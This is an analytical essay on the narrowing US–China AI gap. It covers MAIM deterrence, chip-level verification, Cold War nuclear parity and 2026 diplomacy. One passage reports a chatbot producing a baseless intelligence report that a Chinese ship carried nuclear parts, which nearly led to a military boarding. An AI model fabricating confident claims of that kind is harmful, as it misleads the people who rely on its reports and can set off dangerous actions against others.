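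Near-equality might not last through a recursion, though. Peter Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage while the two were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a small lead into a very large one. In the model of catching up described earlier, this happens if the feedback from better AI is stronger than the spillovers to the follower. Parity would then offer little reassurance, because each country would have to worry that the other might leap ahead.

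RAND's alternatives rely on denying success to an attacker instead of threatening AI projects. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", Washington and Beijing would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch them closely, avoid falling far behind and make their own systems hard to disrupt. This and Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy both conflict with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. Delaney points out that a government wanting MAIM to work would avoid the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing and would not have to use missiles. Few governments would readily accept this, especially since the same weakness would let spies steal their models.

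### Cyber operations between near-equals

Cyberattacks are the lowest rung of MAIM's ladder, but states also use them for many other purposes. Similar skill at cyberattacks might restrain both sides. Fearon argues that if each side might already have broken into the other's military systems, neither could trust a complicated operation to go as planned. A commander whose communications failed would not know whether an enemy or a fault had caused the failure. Fearon thinks this would be a "mild force for peace" if the two sides were about equally skilled, because starting a war would be riskier. But if only one side could disable the other's systems and repair its own, its conventional forces would become much more dangerous, at least for a time.

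Mueller notes that even a well-defended target may not deter an attacker if an attempt takes almost no resources. AI reduces the resources needed, since one team can run many agents at once. A state with a narrow lead may also have a reason to act quickly. If its newest model finds a flaw in a rival's network, and the rival will have an equally good model in four months, the flaw may not stay secret much longer than that. Equally good models would also help both states defend themselves by finding the same flaws for them to fix.

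In the second half of 2026, Chinese models were about four to seven months behind American ones on hacking tests, so the two countries' offensive skills were close but not equal. The tests don't measure whether either government would hold back. If the American accusations about distillation are right, operations that were less destructive continued.

The record suggests that the threat of punishment deters the most destructive cyberattacks and little else. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, whereas Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, in 2015 and 2016. But in February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had placed themselves inside American infrastructure networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. If that is right, China was deterred from causing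 a blackout in peacetime but not from preparing to cause one. Better AI could let both sides make more extensive preparations without changing how rarely they use them.

### Limits built into chips

MAIM and its alternatives would be safer if governments could check what their rivals' chips were doing. Miles Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that signals visible from outside a data centre are unlikely to be enough for this. However, a chip can perform only a limited number of calculations per second, so if inspectors knew where the advanced chips were and could account for most of their work, little "dark compute" would be left for a secret project.

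Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building verification into AI chips. A small additional processor in a tamper-resistant case would record what the chip did and could block work that broke agreed rules. If two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, for example, each could verify that the other was not about to leap ahead, without relying on spies or promises.

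Getting rivals to trust the same device is harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the rivals could not agree on a design, each bloc could supply its own checking processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed, so a back door in one would be useless unless the other had it too. As an example, they put the extra cost at 5% with one processor and 10% with two. Representatives of both sides would watch the factories, and an international body would keep a register of chips and data centres.

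Inspectors would also take a few finished chips apart. If they tested one in a thousand, the chance of finding at least one of *n* altered chips would be

1 − 0.999^*n*.

The chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 10% if there are 100 of them, 63% if there are 1,000 and almost 100% if there are 10,000. Sampling would therefore be good at exposing an attempt to equip a large secret data centre, but nearly useless against someone copying a powerful model out of the protected system, because that might take only one altered chip.

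China would have particular reason to worry about a mechanism that could switch chips off, since most of the world's best AI chips come from American companies. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a deliberate flaw in the licensing function could let one bloc restrict the other's chips, so they would not let either bloc design the other's checking processor alone.

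The rule would also have to suit both countries. If it froze each country's compute at its present level, China would remain far behind. An equal cap on training runs would be easier for Beijing to accept, although the country with better training methods would get more out of each run. Even then, both governments would have to register or retire the millions of chips already in use that lack any such mechanism, including those smuggled into China.

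## What happened when the United States lost its nuclear lead

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but by about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up. Vaynman and Williams (2005) put the American stockpile at 200 weapons in 1949, while Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 235. The later American figures in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are rounded estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

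| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 200–235 | 1 | Near-monopoly |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,300 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,300 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,600 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1972 | 26,516 | 14,500 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,400 | None |

The Soviet Union did not catch up in number of warheads until 1978. Historians usually date parity to about 1970 because they compare long-range missiles instead. By then the Soviet Union had about 1,300 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the United States had 1,054. Each country could also have destroyed the other after absorbing a first strike, so the remaining American lead in warheads no longer protected the United States.

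### The end of the monopoly and the talk of preventive war

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, far sooner than American officials had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. Three weeks later the CIA, which had not yet learned of the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies had helped shorten the lag, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow.

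The idea of attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up an arsenal was widespread in the American military after 1945. Gentile, a historian of air power, notes that its advocates were often cryptic because striking first went against a strong American ideal. But in August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

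The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950, warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack. It considered continuing existing policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength, and recommended the build-up. President Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954, when the United States still had over ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

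American leaders had moral objections to attacking first, and they doubted it would work. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. In terms of the bargaining model described earlier, war would have been very destructive and might not have prevented the shift in power.

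Other cases fit this explanation. The United States studied an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but did not carry one out. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate on anything like the scale that the Soviet Union could have in 1950. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so both should be even more restrained than the United States was in 1950.

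The Soviet case is a poor test of whether a country would fight to keep a monopoly, the motive Burdette and Demelash consider most likely to lead to an attack over AGI. American leaders thought they had several more years to decide whether to fight for their nuclear monopoly, but they lost it before they had to choose. A leader in AI could also misjudge how long its advantage will last.

### The missile gap

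In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the world's first ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket of the same type. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

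The missile gap was in America's favour. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now think the true number was about four.

The false belief in a gap sped up the American build-up. In his first months in office, Kennedy accelerated the Polaris missile submarines and expanded production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. But the build-up continued after the evidence for a gap had collapsed. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the Air Force wanted many more and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought Congress would not accept fewer. The total stockpile grew by another 5,700 warheads between 1962 and 1967. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American policy throughout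 the Cold War as a continuous search for superiority, which would explain why better information did so little to slow the build-up.

Correcting the error also had risks. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced publicly that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev could no longer rely on his bluff, and many historians think this was one reason he sent missiles to Cuba the next year. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built ICBMs much faster. A follower may therefore benefit from an exaggerated reputation and react badly to losing it. However, a follower in AI has less room to bluff if it publishes its models.

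### Parity and the agreements of 1972

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their numbers of strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which had less than a fifth as many warheads, refused. Eight years later it accepted a partial freeze. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which both leaders signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972:

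- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. Neither could then hope to shoot down the other's retaliation, so both second strikes were safer.
- The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 ICBM launchers and the United States with 1,054, and it allowed the Soviet Union more missiles on submarines as well. The United States accepted the lower numbers because the agreement left out bombers, of which it had about three times as many, and did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

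The contrast between 1964 and 1972 suggests that a state that is behind will not agree to a freeze that keeps it there. The earlier failure of the Baruch Plan suggests the same. The United States proposed the plan in 1946, during its nuclear monopoly, and under it an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

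Verification had also changed by 1972. The 1964 proposal involved inspections, which Moscow had long resisted, but under SALT each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Better verification might have made a freeze possible even without parity.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached some agreements before parity. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when the United States had more than six times as many warheads. In 1968, when the American stockpile was still about three times as large, they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Both treaties left the balance between the two countries roughly unchanged. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Non-Proliferation Treaty to mutual vulnerability, and by the late 1960s each country was vulnerable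 even though their arsenals were unequal. Rivals may therefore be able to agree on safety rules or on keeping dangerous AI from third parties well before they could agree to cap their own programmes.

The arms race continued after SALT. In 1970 the United States began putting three warheads on each of its newest Minuteman missiles. It eventually had 550 of these missiles, carrying 1,650 warheads, but the agreement counted only their 550 launchers. According to the Department of Energy's figures, the American stockpile grew by about 2,000 warheads in the two years after the signing. Kristensen and Norris's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) dates the peak of the world stockpile, at over 70,000 warheads, to 1986. Parity made it possible to limit what satellites could count, but both countries kept competing in areas the agreements did not cover.

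### Did more warheads win crises?

If nuclear superiority gave the United States leverage, parity should have reduced that leverage. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue that people who believe in this leverage confuse deterrence with compellence, which means forcing a rival to give something up. Two statistical papers in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions.

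Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that a state with more warheads than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of war, which makes the other side more likely to back down. He tested this on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, ranging from the Korean War to the standoff after the 2001 attack on India's parliament. He divided the crises into 26 pairs of opponents and recorded each pair from both sides, which gave 52 observations. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (Kroenig, 2013), he reports that states with more warheads than their opponents achieved their goals 53% of the time, compared with 15% for states with fewer.

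*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) used Sechser's newer Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which contains more than 200 demands to change the status quo, each backed by a threat of force. They found that nuclear-armed states succeeded with 20% of their threats and other states with more than 30%. They explain that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory intact, and that carrying out a nuclear threat would harm the state that made it far more than winning most disputes would benefit it.

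The papers differ partly because they study different things. Kroenig compares nuclear-armed states with one another in any serious confrontation, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear-armed states with states that have no nuclear weapons, and count only demands for change, known as compellence. Kroenig counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 as an American victory, but Sechser and Fuhrmann regard it as deterrence at most, since the United States was protecting the status quo. Kroenig replies that compellence and deterrence are often impossible to tell apart. American pressure over Cuba in 1962 was compellence if the status quo included the Soviet missiles, and deterrence if it didn't.

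Kroenig also reads the same 20 crises differently from Sechser and Fuhrmann. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that the superior side won only 10 of them, no better than a coin flip, but that comparison is misleading because nobody won in eight of the other ten. By Kroenig's count, at least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 crises, and at least one inferior state did so in four.

Other objections to Kroenig's paper are stronger. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, point out that recording every pair twice makes a small sample look larger. They also object to his treatment of the 1961 Berlin crisis, which the Soviet Union won although the United States had far more warheads. Kroenig compared the Soviet arsenal separately with the British and French ones, so a defeat for the superior alliance counted as four observations in favour of superiority.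 When Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the effect of superiority disappeared. Kroenig answers that allies don't always act together, as in the Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington pressed Britain and France to withdraw.

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran his analysis. In the original, a pattern this strong would have appeared only 0.3% of the time if superiority made no difference. Fixing a coding error that had grouped the observations wrongly raised the figure to 4%, and a better correction for small samples raised it to 7%, just above the usual limit of 5%. The result's fragility matters more than whether it passes that limit. In most of their tests, leaving out a single crisis was enough to make the effect statistically insignificant. They found a more consistent link between winning and having a secure second strike, but they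 warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

Kroenig objects that in some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's results, which use the larger dataset, weaker states seem better at coercion than strong ones. This may be because states choose their demands to suit their strength. Suppose a strong state demands 80% of a disputed territory and a weak one demands 20%, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates are equal, but on average the strong state gains 40% of the territory and the weak one 10%.

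States also choose which crises to enter. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that a state that expects a confrontation will avoid it if clearly outmatched. The crises that do occur would therefore be between well-matched opponents, and nobody could predict their outcomes by comparing arsenals. Nuclear strength should matter mainly when a threat surprises the target. Their 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that about 30% of attempts at nuclear compellence succeeded.

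The evidence therefore doesn't show that the United States lost much bargaining power as its nuclear advantage shrank. But it doesn't rule out a loss, because neither dataset would include a state that avoided a crisis or quietly asked for less.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and shows which policies are unlikely to transfer. The lessons about how governments behave carry over best, since they don't depend on how nuclear weapons work. Governments misjudge how far ahead they are, keep building after a mistaken fear has passed, and reject limits that would keep them in second place.

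SALT depends much more on the properties of nuclear weapons. Governments owned the missiles and could decide on their own to stop building them. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government would first have to impose limits on its own firms. Stopping a missile programme also saves money, whereas a cap on AI could reduce a country's sales, productivity and medical research. Even a government that trusted its rival might find those losses too great.

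Satellites disproved the missile gap because an ICBM of that time needed a large, fixed launch site. Satellites can see data centres just as easily, but not the models inside them. The extra warheads on Minuteman posed a milder form of this problem, since they made each launcher more powerful without changing the number of launchers. Better training methods similarly make a data centre more powerful without adding chips, so a cap on chips would not limit capability.

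AI models are also far easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Fuchs's information saved Soviet scientists time, but they still had to build reactors and produce plutonium for their first bomb, then produce more for each bomb after it. A country that copies a model needs only chips to run it. A treaty to keep a dangerous model from spreading to other countries would therefore need much tighter security than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which could rely on controlling nuclear material.

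A lead in AI might also give a state more leverage than a nuclear lead. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats are weak because the weapons can't seize what is in dispute and the consequences of using them are too severe. Neither reason applies well to AI. A government could disrupt one port's computers for a day, or cut off a country's access to a model, without starting a catastrophe. Their finding is therefore poor evidence that a lead in AI would be useless for coercion.

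The most important difference is that beyond a certain number, additional nuclear weapons add little. In the late 1960s McNamara's Pentagon estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Doubling the number would have raised these figures only to 39% and 77%. Once both countries could deliver that much after absorbing a first strike, an advantage of two to one was worth little, although neither government ever fully accepted this.

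Nobody has identified a level of AI capability that would be enough. One may exist for particular tasks. For example, if two countries' models can already find every flaw in a piece of software, better models would not help either country with that task. But for research or weapons design, a more capable model may always be worth having. Without an agreed level, two countries that are equal today would still have reason to fear each other's next model, and negotiators would have no obvious limit to set in a treaty.

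## How Washington and Beijing have responded to the narrower gap

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to exchange views on the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not negotiate limits on how capable their AI could become. Meanwhile, each government kept trying to depend less on the other's technology or to deny the other its own, and Washington began to intervene in the release of American models.

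### American controls on chips, models and copying

In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese companies from renting controlled chips abroad, according to Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028*. The Senate had not passed the bill by May, and the Commerce Department eventually addressed the same loophole in its November rule on remote access.

In June President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Claude Fable 5 was probably one of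 them, which would explain the conflicting release dates mentioned earlier.

OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, and the request hardly seems voluntary when the government had just made a competitor withdraw its products. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model needs to pass.

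The steps against distillation were weaker. By May the White House science office had published a memo on the practice, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies. None of this made distillation illegal. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law is uncertain. It also wants American laboratories to be able to share information about attackers more easily.

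According to Chow, Washington faced three questions after Kimi K3's release: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Tight access controls conflict with the goal of adoption abroad, because a foreign company has less reason to build on an American model if Washington can withdraw it at short notice, as it did in June.

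### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. He dislikes the term AI, and that same day he ordered the federal government to replace it. The accord therefore concerns today's models as well as superintelligence as researchers use the word.

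The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

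Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures at American companies, not to Chinese progress. The accord, which no Chinese company signed, does little to change the incentives that a close race creates. A company may lose some reputation if it breaks a moral commitment, but it can still lose customers to a less careful rival if it keeps one.

### China's open models, domestic chips and proposals for global rules

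China's government encourages open-weight models but has left most decisions about publishing them to companies. Its AI Plus plan supports open-source AI, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "openness" in AI development while American officials were accusing Chinese laboratories of copying. In May, Anthropic thought Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models to themselves, but Moonshot has published the weights of both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

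Beijing has also limited its companies' use of foreign chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and in 2026 Beijing held up imports of the H200s that Washington had approved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If so, Beijing is giving up compute now to be less dependent on foreign chips later. That makes sense if the competition will last for decades, but could be a serious mistake if the next two or three years are decisive.

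China has its own export controls to bargain with. In October 2025 it announced wide restrictions on rare earth exports, including case-by-case reviews of sales for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the restrictions for a year. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments have since extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. The extension presumably keeps the restrictions suspended until then.

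China has been more willing than the United States to support international rules on AI. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) describes another appeal by Xi in November 2026. At that month's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

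These positions fit each country's place in the competition. Common rules that slowed the frontier would hold back the leader more than the follower, and an organisation in Shanghai would give China more say over the rules. Xi's proposals are therefore weak evidence that he is concerned about safety, though his concern may be sincere.

### The September summit and the dialogue

The two governments discussed AI as part of their trade talks in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one.

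Trump and Xi then agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The American statement calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese statement calls it the "AI Dialogue" and says in November. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". But neither the Chinese statement nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the term.

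A near miss may have made the incident channel seem more urgent. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (王智远, 2026) retells a CNN report of 18 September about an episode that spring, during the US-Iran conflict. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst rechecked the report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

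王 suggests that this episode led to the channel, on the grounds that the New York talks began two days after CNN's report. Neither government has said so, and the timing alone is weak evidence.

Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, and 王 says the two sides had not settled who would decide what counts as a serious threat to national security. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The dialogue's agenda left out chip controls, the restrictions that matter most to the balance between the two countries.

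Within days of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). At the summit, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His position is consistent with the agreement if he sees the channel as a way to avoid accidental conflict and not as a step toward joint rules.

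Bessent described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access took effect. It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place that month. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November.

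The main result from Shenzhen was a pledge about military AI. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no *major* operation should begin without a human. Either version covers more than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

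The pledge would not have prevented the mistake about the cargo ship, because people requested the chatbot's report, believed it and ordered the boarding. An analyst with the time and skill to check the evidence stopped the operation, but a rule that only requires human involvement does not guarantee that the people involved will have that time or skill.

### Strategies and the gap each assumes

People who disagree about what to do next often disagree about how large the gap is or how large it could become.

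| Strategy | What it assumes about the gap | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a lead | Better controls can widen it to a year or more | Spillovers that controls cannot stop |
| Compete on adoption and price | It will stay small, or matters less than use | AI research that speeds itself up and widens the gap |
| Deter | Even a small gap could suddenly become decisive | Projects that rivals can't see or sabotage |
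| Negotiate limits | It is small enough that each side needs the other's restraint | A leader that expects to pull away |

Anthropic makes the most detailed case for restoring a lead. It argues that Chinese laboratories stay close by using smuggled or rented American chips and by distilling American models. If Washington stopped both practices, the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The country in the lead would also get dangerous capabilities first. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic did, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before American companies had a comparable tool for finding the flaws.

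The main objection is that spillovers are hard to stop. The catch-up model described earlier gives a rough idea of how hard. Suppose the gap was 5 points in May 2026 and the American frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year. Suppose also that controls immediately slow China's own progress from 9 points a year to 7 and halve *k*, the yearly rate at which spillovers close the gap, from 1 to 0.5. By the start of 2028 the gap would be about 10 points, or just under nine months. For the gap to reach 12 months by then, the controls would have to stop more than four fifths of all spillovers, including those from published research and from people changing jobs. Even if the controls stopped all spillovers, the lead would be only about 14 months.

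Anthropic expects AI to speed up AI research, which could widen the gap faster. Its plan therefore depends on better enforcement and on American research accelerating more than Chinese research. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, because it competes with companies that give their models away, but independent estimates support its argument about compute.

Others would compete on adoption and price, arguing that a small difference between models matters less than how widely people use them. China's AI Plus programme follows this approach, and the Trump administration also promotes exports of American chips, models and software. Chinese companies have had some success on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. American models had 76% of use there in September 2025. A year later, Chinese models were processing 61.2 trillion tokens a week, about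 three times as many as American ones, according to 王. Marketplace figures like these exaggerate the change because they leave out most direct sales. Even Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. The strategy would fail if the leader's models gained an ability that no amount of cheap, widely used AI could match, such as automating AI research.

Deterrence through threats of sabotage could work even between governments that distrust each other, but a mistaken or premature attack could start a war. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted such a policy. Bessent has instead called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability is right, that lead would give American defenders four to seven months to find and fix flaws before anyone could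 download a model able to exploit them.

The case for negotiating is that when the gap is small, neither country can slow down alone without risking its position. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, made a proposal along these lines in Caixin. Abiri points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Verifying compliance would again be the main obstacle.

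Anthropic thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. The nuclear record only partly supports this. It suggests that such a lead might be compatible with shared safety tests, which Bessent hoped to discuss, but would make Beijing less willing to accept a cap on its models.

### Does fear of losing the lead weaken regulation?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also by Abiri, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri rejects the three assumptions behind this belief: that a lead will last, that rules substantially slow developers down, and that moving faster without them makes a country safer.

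His evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This appears to be a percentage of Arena ratings, which has no fixed meaning. Epoch AI's estimate of an average seven-month lag is better evidence for the same conclusion. But even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal to a defender looking for security flaws.

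Abiri argues that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and can encourage investment. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, which may not be a good guide to AI. The June framework shows that some rules need not slow companies much. A company that gave the government the full 30 days would delay its release by at most that long, which is a sixth to a quarter of a lead of four to six months. It could keep developing its next model in the meantime, so its lead in finished models need not shrink.

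There is good evidence that American politicians use the race with China as an argument against regulation. Trump cited American leadership as his reason for resisting new guardrails. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". That May the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said the United States would lose to China without it.

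It is much less clear that the *narrowing* of the gap caused any of this. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so he cannot have been reacting to R1's success. Fear of China also didn't always prevent regulation. The Senate removed the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1, and a California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents took effect in January 2026.

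The federal government also imposed new restrictions in 2026, forcing the withdrawal of Anthropic's models before Kimi K3 appeared and tightening the chip controls afterward. These measures are evidence against the simple claim that competition leads to deregulation, but most of them control who can obtain American technology. Rules on how carefully companies develop it are still largely voluntary. Fear of losing the lead seems to have made Washington more willing to restrict access than to require safe development.

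Competition has led China to loosen its AI rules but not remove them. The 2023 draft of its rules on generative AI would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. Developers of many public services still have to pass a security assessment, though much of the assessment concerns political content. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations, according to Anthropic.

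Abiri and Anthropic both believe a close race discourages governments from regulating, but they disagree about what to do. Anthropic wants the United States to build a lead first so that it has room to set rules. Abiri thinks no such lead would last, so waiting for one would mean never regulating.
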